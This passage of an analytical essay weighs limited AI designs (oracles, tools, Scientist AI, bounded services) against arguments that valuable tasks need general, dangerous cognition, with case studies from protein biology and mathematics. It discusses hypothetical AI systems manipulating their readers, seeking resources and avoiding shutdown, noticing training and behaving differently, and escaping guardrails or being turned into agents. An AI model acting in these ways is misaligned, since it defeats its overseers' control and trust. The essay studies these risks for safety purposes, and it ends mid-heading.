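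Both reward rules assume that the oracle is trying to earn the specified reward, one question at a time. Bob's original objection was that builders may not know how to give it such a goal. If training gave a counterfactual oracle goals about events after its shutdown, withholding the reward would not stop it from manipulating its readers. The low-bandwidth oracle has another safeguard, because even with the wrong goal it can only choose from the list.

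### Would a tool stay a tool?

In a 2012 critique of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, questioned whether a powerful AI needs to pursue goals at all. He distinguished tools from agents. Both might calculate which action would best achieve some aim, but an agent carries out the action, while a tool shows its user the calculation, the likely results and some alternatives. Google Maps, for example, works out a good route and leaves the driver to decide whether to follow it. Karnofsky thought that software generally developed as tools, and that people could use very capable tools to study the dangers of agents before building any. In his view, MIRI had neglected this possibility.

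Yudkowsky replied the following month that Google Maps is reassuring only because its job is simple. Its users know what a road is and can see whether a route gets them where they want to go. A tool that planned new medical technology would search through far more possibilities and might recommend something whose consequences no user could work out. It would also have to select which of countless consequences to mention, which requires a good model of what people care about. A plan could therefore be disastrous because of something the tool's summary left out, even if the tool wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

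Alignment Forum's *Oracle AI* reports the more abstract objection that any system with correct beliefs is already optimising towards a goal, because it must select those beliefs from a much larger number of incorrect ones. That is true in a sense, but it doesn't make every predictor an agent. A system can search for the belief that best fits its data without searching for ways to make the world fit its beliefs. Yudkowsky's point about plans that nobody can check is a more serious problem for Karnofsky.

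In his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that agents would outcompete tools. A person has to read a tool's advice and act on it, which is expensive and, in work like share trading, far too slow. Agents may also become more intelligent because they can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and which calculations deserve more time, and then learn from the results. Companies that start with tools therefore have good reasons to let them make more of the decisions.

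The industry has largely moved toward agents, as Branwen expected. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe the leading AI companies as increasingly focused on general-purpose agents, and they attribute this to competition for profit and military advantage. Karnofsky could still be right that tools would be safer, but a tool has to be good enough for people to choose it, or governments and companies have to agree to limit the agents.

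### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues propose a new kind of tool called Scientist AI. It would have a world model that generates theories to explain its data and an inference system that uses those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the same system.

The 2025 paper gives three possible uses for Scientist AI: speeding up research in fields such as medicine, checking the actions that AI agents propose, and helping people find safer ways to build superintelligence. Using it to check agents might strengthen the world's defences without a single decisive act, but only if the agents' developers install it and accept its refusals.

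The proposal only partly escapes Branwen's problem. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next to reach a goal, carrying out the answer and reporting the result. They would rely on technical guardrails, security and law to prevent this.

LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is developing the system. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed theoretical account of it. The system's central component, the Predictor, estimates how likely a statement is to be true given the evidence. Two rules about its training are meant to stop it from acquiring goals.

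The first rule is that the training data must record claims as things people said. Suppose somebody writes online that a certain drug cures headaches. An ordinary language model learns to produce similar text. The Predictor's training data would instead record that a particular person made this claim on a particular date, which is true whether or not the drug works. "The drug cures headaches" becomes a separate statement, and the Predictor has to estimate its probability alongside other explanations for the post, such as the writer having a financial interest. Users who ask whether the drug works can then get that estimate rather than a prediction of what people would say about it. The hope is that the system can also learn about human ambitions and lies as facts to explain, without learning to imitate them.

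The other rule, which the paper calls consequence invariance, is that training must never favour a Predictor because of what its predictions cause. The developers train it on a fixed set of data. They can't reward it for good results in the world or choose between saved versions by comparing their accuracy after release. They may use later records of what happened as evidence when they train a new Predictor. The Predictor may still forecast the effects of an action, including the effects of its own answers.

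A separate program, the scaffold, controls how predictions are used. Before releasing one, it has the Predictor estimate how much the release would increase the odds of a specified harm compared with saying nothing, and it withholds the prediction if the increase is too large. This design is meant to confine any pursuit of goals to code that people can inspect. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that proposes installing a software patch. The Predictor would estimate the likely consequences, but other safeguards would verify the patch independently.

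The scaffold also has to deal with predictions that affect their own outcome. If a bank's customers trust the system, a forecast of a bank run could cause one, while a forecast of calm could prevent it, so either forecast could come true. The counterfactual oracle avoids this by predicting what would happen if nobody saw the answer. The Predictor can instead estimate what would follow from each possible announcement, and the scaffold then uses a published rule to choose among the self-consistent announcements. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes a way to choose that leaves no one any discretion. The rule still has to be written with care, because whoever writes it is in effect deciding whether the bank fails.

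### What the safety theorem proves

Even without a reward for manipulation, training might produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit. They prove that

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

To define R, they group randomly initialised Predictors by their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the ideal ones. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. For example, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, training would produce a dangerous Predictor at most one time in a million.

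They expect R to be tiny because a serious harm would usually require many mistakes in the same direction. In their example, a mental-health chatbot gradually harms 100 users, and the Predictor wrongly approves 100 critical messages to each. If these 10,000 errors were independent and each had a 1% chance of happening, the chance of all of them happening would be 10 to the power of −20,000.

That number depends entirely on independence, which the theorem doesn't assume. A Predictor that mistakenly believes a certain kind of flattery is harmless, for example, could approve all 10,000 messages for that one reason. The paper partly allows for this. It excludes harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and warns that its estimate could fail if dangerous errors coincide with common ones. The harmlessness of a typical random network doesn't help much either, because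 R also covers the extremely rare random networks that predict as well as a trained one, and nobody has any experience with those.

The proof takes only a few lines. The hard part is showing that C and R are small, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice. They suggest searching for dangerous Predictors among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute a claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove the claim.

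A real system would need more than the theorem to be safe. It would also depend on a separate assumption that the Predictor stays safe behind the guardrail over a long series of answers, and this is needed even if the Predictor draws the best possible conclusions from its data. The theorem doesn't cover deliberate misuse, agents that people build on top of the Predictor, or several Predictors interacting. A Predictor might also have internal beliefs it can't express in words, so its explanations could leave out something important. The paper lists requirements for preparing the training data but doesn't give a finished algorithm.

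The experimental work is at an early stage. In one study listed by LawZero, researchers disturbed the internal activity of existing language models while the models processed a chosen sentence, either by switching off some of it or by adding random noise. The models, which had between 8 and 32 billion parameters, could easily identify the disturbed sentence, often with perfect accuracy. With examples, they could also learn to tell the two disturbances apart. Developers sometimes use the switching-off method during training, so a model might be able to notice that it is in training and behave differently there. This is a reason to distrust safety tests that measure only behaviour, but the study did not test a Scientist AI. According to LawZero (2026), computing resources that the chip company NVIDIA donated in July will help it train and evaluate the core components at scale.

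### Evidence from ordinary language models

Today's language models offer some indirect evidence, because developers first train them only to predict text before adding other kinds of training. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, argues that training on prediction alone should give "a predictor, not an agent", and that this has remained true as models have grown much larger. In early 2024 he put the chance that prediction training by itself would cause catastrophic misalignment at 5–10%. About two years later he had lowered it to 1–5%, though he still thought the pattern might break at some point.

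This supports the idea that a system can become very good at prediction without acquiring goals of its own. It also makes ordinary text prediction look less dangerous than Bengio and colleagues fear, since they think a model that learns to imitate people may well learn human drives. But the two views are closer than they seem, because a model that only predicts text can still imitate a scheming character, and Hubinger thinks later training can accidentally select for such characters. He had put the chance of this being catastrophic at 10–15%.

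Hubinger worries most about reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world, to which he had given 20–25%. For example, a system trained to run a business profitably over several years learns that it helps to gather resources and influence and to avoid being shut down. Scientist AI's training rules forbid this kind of learning. Hubinger expects developers to do more of this training, because an AI that could run a company would be worth a lot of money.

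## The argument that valuable tasks need general cognition

Running a company is worth a lot of money partly because it involves so many kinds of problem, from hiring staff to outguessing competitors. A system that could do it well could probably do much else, and some of that would be dangerous. This is an instance of Yudkowsky's first reason for thinking that limited AI is hard, namely that most interesting accomplishments seem to require general cognition. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

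1. Tasks valuable enough to change humanity's situation cross many domains and meet obstacles that nobody foresaw.
2. Getting past those obstacles takes search and modelling that work in any domain.
3. Such abilities come from shared machinery, so a designer can't set one of them high and another low.
4. The same machinery supports dangerous abilities, such as deceiving people or planning to take control from them.
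5. A system that can do the task is therefore not much safer than an unrestricted one.

Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, debated most of these steps at length in September 2021, with Nate Soares of MIRI moderating. Ngo was more optimistic. Yudkowsky insisted throughout that his claims hold only by default. He said that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build even a superintelligence that believes 2 + 2 = 5. He was concerned about the systems that people will find first, using something like current methods and with little time before somebody else builds a dangerous one.

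### One task, many kinds of work

Developing a new medicine shows how much a single valuable task can involve, though it would not be a pivotal act. The table gives rough judgements of what each stage requires.

| Stage | Broad knowledge | Long plans | Models of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a target, such as a protein involved in the disease | Yes | No | No |
| Design a molecule that acts on the target | No | No | No |
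| Make the molecule and test it on cells | Some | No | No |
| Test its safety in animals | Some | Some | No |
| Develop a way to manufacture it | Some | Yes | No |
| Run clinical trials | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Apply for approval | Yes | Some | Yes |

A narrow system seems suited to designing a drug molecule but not to running clinical trials, because patients drop out, forget doses and sometimes report feeling better only because they expected to.

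Coordinating the stages may be harder than any one of them. If one trial patient in fifty develops liver damage, chemists might alter the molecule, doctors might lower the dose, or geneticists might find a test that identifies the vulnerable patients. The company might also give up and try another target. Choosing between these options means comparing answers from several fields. The first premise refers to this kind of comparison, which is needed because the best solution to a problem in one field may come from another.

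An obvious objection is that no single person does all this either. Drug companies divide the work among chemists, statisticians and lawyers, and people could likewise divide it among narrow AI systems and coordinate them. Ngo made a similar point with an analogy to evolution. Some things that are trivial for a human engineer, such as a spinning wheel, are very hard for evolution to produce, so animals that evolved with a little human help might turn out very different from animals that evolved alone. Similarly, less general AI might achieve much more when people supply the abilities it lacks.

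The comparison with a drug company is weaker than it looks because every specialist in the company has general intelligence. When a drug trial goes wrong, a chemist can understand the doctors' explanation and think of a chemical solution. A program that only designs molecules needs someone to restate the medical problem as a chemical one. People can do this in medicine, but it is less clear that they could do it for a task that no human organisation has ever managed.

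### Deep and shallow problem-solving

The second premise depends on a distinction between two ways a system can be good at something. It can memorise an enormous number of shallow patterns, each of which works on cases close to those it has already met, or it can learn deeper patterns that also work on unfamiliar problems. Yudkowsky put GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, mostly in the shallow category. One test for shallowness is to give a system an example slightly outside its training data and see whether it fails. He wanted to say that a model might learn to multiply 27 by 18 without being able to work out the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18, but he admitted that Codex, OpenAI's programming model, had already shown these abilities to be very close.

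Training might produce deep patterns because a hard problem contains many subproblems, and a set of patterns that fit together and solve all of them may be easier to find than a separate solution for each. Yudkowsky's main example was human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who could chip flint handaxes and outwit others, and the resulting abilities were also enough for nuclear physics and building nuclear power stations. People can design cars even though they have no "Car Design Cortex" comparable to the visual cortex. Other animals, whose abilities are more specialised, never learned to smelt iron for better claws, though it would have been useful to them.

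A system also needs a great deal of practice to learn shallow patterns. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody can let a system fail a million times at building nanotechnology, so a system that succeeds must generalise far beyond its training. Similarly, in drug development, a program can test millions of simulated molecules, but no one can run millions of clinical trials.

Yudkowsky thought one kind of hard work, proving mathematical theorems, might not need deep cognition. He imagined aliens who would trade an aligned superintelligence for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a difficult problem in number theory. He would then try to build an AI mathematician, trained by self-play, that memorised vast numbers of shallow proof patterns and searched through combinations of them. He wasn't sure this would work, but he thought it would be much easier than the real problem.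 If a pivotal act required only such a proof, he thought, it would immediately become the obvious thing to work on.

Yudkowsky gave three reasons why science is more dangerous than proving theorems. People have to understand and judge a scientific result, whereas a small program can check a proof. The system has to model the real world to form hypotheses about it. It may also have to invent experiments, which means searching for actions by their consequences. A system that only analysed data it had no part in collecting, such as particle collider records, would fall between mathematics and active science. He accepted that this would be a real reduction in danger, but he knew of no pivotal act for which such a system would be enough.

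Ngo doubted that hard scientific work requires much goal-directedness. Human brains evolved under strong selection for gaining power and very little for doing science. People evolved in a harsh environment and in societies that rewarded power-seeking. Genes also can't pass on what parents have learned, so each child has to learn it again, which favours flexible learners who act for themselves. An AI that learns from scientific problems faces none of these pressures, so it might reach Einstein's level in science well before it reached a comparable level at taking over the world.

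Ngo also suggested training systems only on experiments that last a few hours or days. Such a system might reason very well in the short term but lose track of what it was doing after a week, because it had never needed a long memory. Yudkowsky replied that systems can exceed limits like this. He recalled that a language model called Transformer-XL had been trained with an attention window of roughly 380 tokens (pieces of text) and then worked with about 4,000. After seeing that tenfold increase, he would not have been surprised by a hundredfold one.

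He accepted Ngo's comparison between science and seeking power as literally true, but thought that people who don't know what the two have in common will always overestimate the gap between them. He couldn't explain this similarity to Ngo's satisfaction, and said people might need something like homework exercises to see it. This leaves the second premise plausible for tasks that allow little practice and unproven for the rest.

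### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky illustrates the third premise with a system that drives red cars very well but can't drive blue ones. Builders might train it to refuse blue cars, but they would struggle to make it incapable of driving them, because almost everything it learned from red cars carries over. This matters for limited AI because refusal keeps a system safe only as long as its goals or controls hold up, while lacking the ability keeps it safe in that respect even if its goals are bad.

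*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* takes the premise further and treats general intelligence as all-or-nothing. It compares general intelligence to Turing-completeness: a computing system that meets a modest set of requirements can carry out any computation, and one that just misses them can't. The world has many levels, such as particles, markets and the plots of stories, each with its own rules. Nobody knows in advance which level the next problem will involve, so the essay concludes that a capable agent must be able to model anything. On this view, a system capable of genius-level engineering is also capable of genius-level scheming, although a new general system may start out weak because its general component has little computing power and simpler habits often override it.

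The analogy doesn't fully support the essay's argument. Turing-completeness concerns what a system could compute with unlimited time and memory, not how well it does any particular job, and two Turing-complete machines can differ enormously in speed. Even if the same general mechanism were behind skill at both chemistry and persuasion, a system could be far better at one than the other because of what it had practised and what it knew.

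People can't settle the matter by intuition either. Yudkowsky thought that someone who doesn't know how abilities work will imagine them as more separate than they are. Ngo answered that ignorance also leads people to lump separate abilities together, and Yudkowsky agreed. For example, someone who had never heard of separate brain areas for vision and hearing might assume that any creature that sees must also hear.

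Arbital makes the related point that a designer has to know how a system's abilities actually divide before she can tell which limits will be easy to impose. Many people have suggested curbing an AI's ambitions by removing its "drive" or "emotion", which assumes that ambition is a separate part. In the standard theoretical model, an agent chooses whatever action has the highest expected score, so there is no such part to remove. The third premise is therefore best read as a warning about limits chosen without this knowledge, and it leaves open whether a workable dividing line exists.

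### Where the danger comes from

Ngo described to Yudkowsky a system that only solves hypothetical problems and writes down its plans for people to read. Yudkowsky agreed that this design was coherent and noticeably less dangerous. But if someone describes the actual world to the system as a hypothetical, it produces plans for the actual world without any change to how it works. Yudkowsky concluded that most of the danger comes from powerful planning itself, whether or not the planner has goals about the real world.

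Soares tried to clarify this in a written summary. He imagined a plan that would bring wealth and fame to almost anyone who followed it, whatever went wrong. Such a plan has to deal with setbacks and rivals, perhaps with superhuman advice on finding a competitor's psychological weak points. It would be alarming whatever produced it. Soares compared good plans to lasers, because all their parts push in the same direction. A bad plan might trade five oranges for two apples and then the two apples for four oranges, losing an orange. The difficulty is that people want a plan to correct for every disturbance except their own attempts to stop or redirect it.

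This is convincing for plans that have to succeed against opposition, but much valuable work has no opponent. A plan for manufacturing a drug has to correct for impurities and changes in temperature, which doesn't require understanding people. Ngo asked whether training could produce a system that spent 99% of its effort on the technical problem and 1% on manipulating whoever carried out the plan. Yudkowsky said that a system designing nanomachines would be lethal if it spent 1% of its thinking on how to kill its operators, so the share would have to be too small for it ever to work out how.

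Ngo then proposed comparing the reward such a designer would gain from starting to model people with the reward from becoming a better engineer. If the first is very small, training would do little to develop that ability. Yudkowsky replied that human abilities did not arise that way, since our ancestors gained nothing from nuclear power. Ngo thought this was true of humans only because each generation has to learn so much from scratch.

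Yudkowsky was asked, in effect, whether an AI could be excellent at nanotechnology without also being superhuman at manipulating people. He answered, "Perhaps, but not by default". AlphaFold 2, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins without any skill at manipulation. If designing nanomachines posed no challenge different in kind from predicting protein shapes, he said, people could perhaps do it safely with a successor to AlphaFold 2. He didn't believe this, but he counted a nanoengineer built from shallow patterns, one that never learned enough to understand the wider world and the humans in it, among the more plausible lucky breaks. So the fourth premise depends heavily on which task somebody chooses.

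### The claim that no weak pivotal act exists

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* also contains a shorter argument that makes no assumptions about shared machinery. He claimed that an AI weak enough to be safe could not do anything that would stop other AIs from destroying the world. People can't do this themselves today, because rivals about as capable as they are would resist. The AI must therefore do something that people were nowhere near working out for themselves, so weakness can't be what makes it safe.

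In the 2021 conversation, he had applied the same reasoning to advice. A program that prints "go save the world" is perfectly safe, but nobody needs it. A useful plan is one that people couldn't have thought of themselves, and finding it requires an accurate understanding of many complicated things.

The weak point is the step from "people can't do it" to "only a dangerous system can". People can't do some jobs because there is too much work, or because the work involves more patterns than anyone can hold in mind. AlphaFold 2 did what biologists could not do by thought alone, and it poses no threat of taking over. Yudkowsky therefore needs the narrower claim that stopping rival AI projects is not that kind of job. He may be right, but his evidence is mostly that people have looked for a weak pivotal act and failed to find one. The strength of that evidence depends on how well they searched,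 and it gives little reason to rule out plans that combine several weak systems.

Ngo offered two candidates. AI could monitor potentially dangerous projects well enough for the United States and China to work together without each suspecting the other of racing in secret. Or it could demonstrate the danger convincingly enough to make leaders slow development down. Yudkowsky replied that governments would not accept enough monitoring, and that the AI contributes so little to the first plan that people might as well carry it out now. He thought the second required superhuman manipulation, about the worst ability to try to align.

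Neither reply is decisive. Monitoring that is too expensive or intrusive with human inspectors might become acceptable if AI made it cheap and discreet. A demonstration can persuade people just by showing them something true, such as an AI breaking into a system its owners believed was secure.

### Many bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler combined some of the objections so far into a complete alternative. He proposed that a large collection of AI systems, each providing a bounded service, could together do everything people expect from a general agent. He called this comprehensive AI services, and intended "comprehensive" to cover as much as the "general" in artificial general intelligence.

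His main example is a translation system, which receives a text, returns a translation and is then finished. The system might benefit from superhuman knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology, but training that rewards both quality and efficiency would direct all this knowledge towards translating. A system can therefore have broad knowledge without having broad goals, which weakens the link between the table's first column and the need for a general agent.

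Drexler deals with unforeseen obstacles by including services that develop new services. When a problem arises that no existing system can handle, development systems build one that can, under human guidance. The new system doesn't need the ability to develop others. A program that designs aircraft, for example, doesn't need to know how to train other programs. This partly sidesteps the third premise. Even if a designer can't reduce a general mind's knowledge of planes, she can train one system on cars and another on planes. She can also limit each system's inputs, compress the system to remove what its task doesn't require, and restart it from a saved copy so that it remembers nothing from earlier jobs. Independent systems can check each other's proposals.

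He applied the idea to medical research, where he thought assigning the whole job to one agent had no clear technical advantage. Ethics, law and institutional rules already require human oversight there, so oversight is part of the task. AI could make oversight more effective by describing a research proposal's likely human consequences, or by predicting which parts people would object to and pointing them out. In the liver-damage case, separate systems would work out the new molecule, the lower dose and the genetic test, and people would choose among them.

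Drexler acknowledged the criticism that so many separate systems might be expensive to develop. He answered that engineers already work this way. For example, a self-driving car that talks to its passengers has separate components for vision, planning and speech. Specialisation looks expensive only to someone who starts with the idea of one unified mind and then tries to divide it.

He also warned that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that interacting services could start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. People could also misuse the services or use them to build a general agent. He thought somebody would probably build one unless others actively prevented it, but he hoped that by then the world would already have superhuman advice and security systems to keep it in check.

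### Soares's reply

In a 2022 review of alignment plans, Soares replied to an imaginary Drexler, who proposed dividing work among separate AI services, and warned that he might be misrepresenting the real Drexler. He expected the plan to fail because either the division would lose what makes intelligence powerful, and the services would never matter, or one service would contain "enough AGI" to bring back the whole alignment problem. He added that undivided systems would improve so quickly that they would end the world before people with separate services could save it.

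The first part is a prediction that nothing useful lies between the two failures, and Soares gave little argument for it in that review. But it does identify the most vulnerable part of Drexler's plan, the service that develops other services. A system that can build a competent AI for any new problem already has very broad abilities. Yudkowsky had told Ngo that writing AI code and modelling human psychology in detail were even more dangerous than designing nanomachines. Drexler's plan uses AI-written AI code to achieve generality, and its safety measures probably involve some detailed modelling of psychology, since they include predicting what people will approve of.

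Drexler could answer that each development job is bounded too, and that people can test the product before anyone uses it. That answer fails if a development system can build in a dangerous fault that the tests miss, which was Bob's objection when Alice wanted her sealed box to propose AI designs. The services plan therefore reduces the problem without removing it, since most of the services could be ordinary and the builders could concentrate their precautions on the few that are not.

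### Necessary, cheaper or dangerous

People on both sides often run together three claims about general systems, and each has different consequences for limited AI.

One claim is that no combination of narrow systems and people could do the job, so general systems are necessary. If this is true, limited AI would fail. It is also the hardest claim to establish, because its defenders have to rule out every way of dividing the task, including ways nobody has thought of. Drug development doesn't support it, since organisations of specialists already produce medicines. For a pivotal act, the main support for the claim is that people have looked for a weak pivotal act and not found one.

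Another step in the five-step argument is that general systems are dangerous. Drexler largely agrees with Yudkowsky about this, which is why Drexler wants to do without them. Ngo's doubts are mostly about how soon the danger appears as ability increases. If AI systems can do superhuman research for several years before they can take over, a fairly general system might do the valuable work in that time. The argument's conclusion follows only if general systems are both necessary and dangerous at the level of ability the task demands.

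The remaining claim is that general systems are merely cheaper or faster. If so, limited AI can do the job, but its builders have to worry about competitors who don't accept the same limits. Soares's point that undivided systems would do the job first is this kind of objection, and it could be correct even if all of Drexler's services worked perfectly.

How much speed a divided system gives up depends on the work. Suppose AI systems need one month for their share of a project, and people need five months to check the results and pass them on. If the project is a medicine that also needs six years of trials, removing the people shortens it from 78 months to 73, a saving of about 6%. If the project is software that needs no trials, removing the people shortens it from six months to one. Developing more powerful AI is much closer to the software case, so careful builders would be at their greatest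 disadvantage in the work that worries Soares most.

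## What specialised and general AI systems have shown

Ngo and Yudkowsky had few working systems to argue from in 2021, but specialised and general AI have both done serious scientific work since. The narrow approach has so far worked better in protein biology, while the general one increasingly works better in mathematics.

### Protein structure

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes, and the shape largely determines what a protein does. Finding one shape by experiment takes months or years. By 2021 biologists had found the shapes of about 100,000 proteins, out of billions whose sequences they knew. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes how AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape from its sequence.

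AlphaFold takes in the protein's sequence, the sequences of related proteins and, where they exist, a few known structures of similar proteins. The related sequences help because two amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together as the protein evolves. AlphaFold keeps a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids and revises it many times. Its designers built some geometry into these revisions. For example, if amino acid A is 4 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) from B, and B is 5 from C, then A can't be more than 9 from C. A second stage uses the table to predict the position of every atom except hydrogen, and gives each part of the prediction a reliability score.

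In 2020 DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in a contest in which teams predict protein structures that experimenters have determined but not yet published. Its median error for the protein backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best entry.

DeepMind trained AlphaFold on published protein structures and on the most confident of its own predictions for about 350,000 other proteins. The training took about eleven days on 128 processor cores and did not cover language, other sciences or people. The finished network can predict the structure of a medium-sized protein in about a minute. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) report that decades of experiments had covered only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins. They used AlphaFold to predict structures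 for nearly all human proteins.

Jumper and colleagues found that the program becomes much less accurate when there are fewer than about 30 related sequences to compare. It is also weak on proteins that get their shape mainly from contact with different proteins. People still have to do most of biology, including deciding which protein matters in a disease, whether blocking it would help, and what to do when a trial goes wrong.

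AlphaFold also relied on work people had done before it existed. They had spent decades producing the protein structures it learned from, and they had a precise question and a fair way to mark the answers. AlphaFold therefore shows that a narrow system can far exceed human ability when people can supply all of this. That is more than many people expected of narrow AI, but less than Yudkowsky's opponents need, because a pivotal task is unlikely to come with 100,000 solved examples.

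Newer specialised models cover more of biology. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that takes a million letters of DNA as input. It predicts thousands of measurements along that stretch, such as how active the genes are and where certain proteins attach, in some cases letter by letter. Earlier models could handle long stretches or give fine detail, but not both.

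Other systems predict how proteins bind to possible drugs. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, can do this but is less reliable for proteins and drugs unlike those in its training data. Isomorphic Labs, a DeepMind spin-off, reported in February 2026 that its Drug Design Engine was more than twice as accurate on the hardest of these cases. On a separate test of how antibodies attach to their targets, the engine scored about 76%, compared with 48% for AlphaFold 3 (Buntz, 2026, *Alphabet-spinoff Isomorphic Labs raises $2.1 billion in quest to ‘solve all disease’*). Several free models now roughly match AlphaFold 3, but the new engine is secret. The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs* notes that nobody has independently replicated the company's results. The company also had not yet given any of its molecules to people.

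General cognition does not seem necessary for predicting the structure and behaviour of molecules. Companies are still building specialised models for this, though they would have every reason to use general ones if those worked better. Whether better predictions lead to better medicines depends on the later stages of drug development, where narrow systems have much less to offer.

### Olympiad mathematics

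Yudkowsky thought proving theorems might need only shallow patterns and a lot of search. Google DeepMind built something close to the AI mathematician he imagined and tested it on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of six very hard problems for school students.

The system, AlphaProof, works in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Given what remains to be proved, a neural network suggests next steps and estimates how many more the proof will need. A search program tries the promising suggestions. According to *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), the network first learned from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then from 300,000 steps in proofs written by people. After that it practised on about 80 million problems and learned from its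 own successes, much as earlier DeepMind programs had learned chess and Go.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trains during the attempt. It generates variants of the problem, some simpler and some more general, and practises on those until it can prove the original. This makes a large difference. On past olympiad problems other than geometry, AlphaProof solved 33% with two minutes of computing on one of Google's AI chips, and 58% with the equivalent of 500 days on one chip. It solved over 70% in number theory and algebra, but only 20% in combinatorics.

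At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof solved three problems, each after two or three days of this extra practice. A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem 19 seconds after receiving it in formal language, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). Together they earned 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. They solved neither combinatorics problem. Students get two sessions of four and a half hours, so AlphaProof had much more time than they do. People also had to translate the problems into formal language before the programs could start.

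AlphaProof was also less specialised than it looks. It did the proving, but it relied heavily on Gemini, Google's general language model. A version of Gemini produced its 80 million practice problems by translating about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. Some olympiad problems also ask for an answer before the proof, such as "find all functions with this property". For these, Gemini suggested hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones.

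General language models overtook it within a year. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a general model had solved five of that year's six problems, scoring 35 points, enough for a gold medal. The models kept to the students' time limits, and they read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. They had some special preparation. Google, for example, gave its version of Gemini extra training in long chains of reasoning and a collection of good solutions to learn from. But neither company needed a separate program for geometry or a person to translate the problems.

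General models have since moved on to research-level problems. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of such problems maintained by the research institute Epoch AI, was about 5% in July 2025. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's general model GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected and slightly smaller version of the set, and that Epoch considered the test saturated. In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. Many include machine-checked proofs, and the company warned that results without them could contain errors.

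Solving problems set by others is still only part of mathematics. Hubert and colleagues pointed out that competition problems use a fixed set of concepts, whereas researchers keep adding new ones. Bob made the same complaint about the provability oracle, because his colleagues spent most of their time thinking up theorems.

In mathematics, a largely specialised system reached the level of a silver medallist, which supports part of Yudkowsky's guess about shallow patterns. The stronger results since then have come from general models. A specialised system might have produced the same results, but anyone who wants the best AI mathematician in 2026 has good reason to start with a general model.

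### A disputed discovery

Biology also offers a recent example of a general system. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced the first results from the company's new biology laboratory. Scientists first noticed CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, as an odd pattern of repeated DNA, and later turned it into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic wanted to know whether its general language model, Claude, could find more such oddities.

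Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 copies of Claude, running as agents, searched a DNA database for 21 hours. They found over 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and chose 20 for closer study, work that Anthropic said would take an expert weeks or months. One agent noticed that some viruses that infect bacteria had short repeated pieces of DNA beside a gene for a known enzyme and a gene for a mystery protein. Human scientists gave the initial instructions and did all the laboratory work.

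NDTV's *Anthropic Says Claude AI Helped Discover Novel Enzyme System* explains that earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself, and that Anthropic claimed to have discovered only the wider system, including the repeats and the second protein. Nobody yet knows what the system does. Other scientists had not reviewed the results when Anthropic published them. A Stanford team had independently described a similar but distinct system.

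The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that a few days later, a University of Copenhagen biologist said the finding matched his team's work, which they had been sharing with Claude. Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek! Enzimi yıllardır çalışan biyolog açıkladı*, a Turkish summary of the same reporting, gives more detail. The biologist, Mestre, said his team had studied the system for four years without publishing and had regularly used Anthropic's models for three. He asked whether Claude had reached the result by its own reasoning or with partial guidance from their work, and he worried that Anthropic might have trained later models on what they had typed. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published description, that it had not trained Claude on users' input,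 and that its biologists had no access to such records.

The dispute is about the step that matters for the argument about general cognition. Once somebody knows to look for repeats beside this kind of gene, an ordinary program can search for them. It is harder to go through thousands of unremarkable genes and realise that one arrangement is strange. If Claude did that unaided, a general system contributed something that the designers of a narrow one would have had to think of first. The public evidence doesn't settle whether it did, or whether the idea came from Copenhagen and Claude mainly contributed speed.

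Even by Anthropic's account, this is one unexplained system, found by agents working with human scientists. This example supports using general AI to decide what is worth investigating, but gives little reason to think that science as a whole requires general AI.

### Why a narrow skill may need wider training

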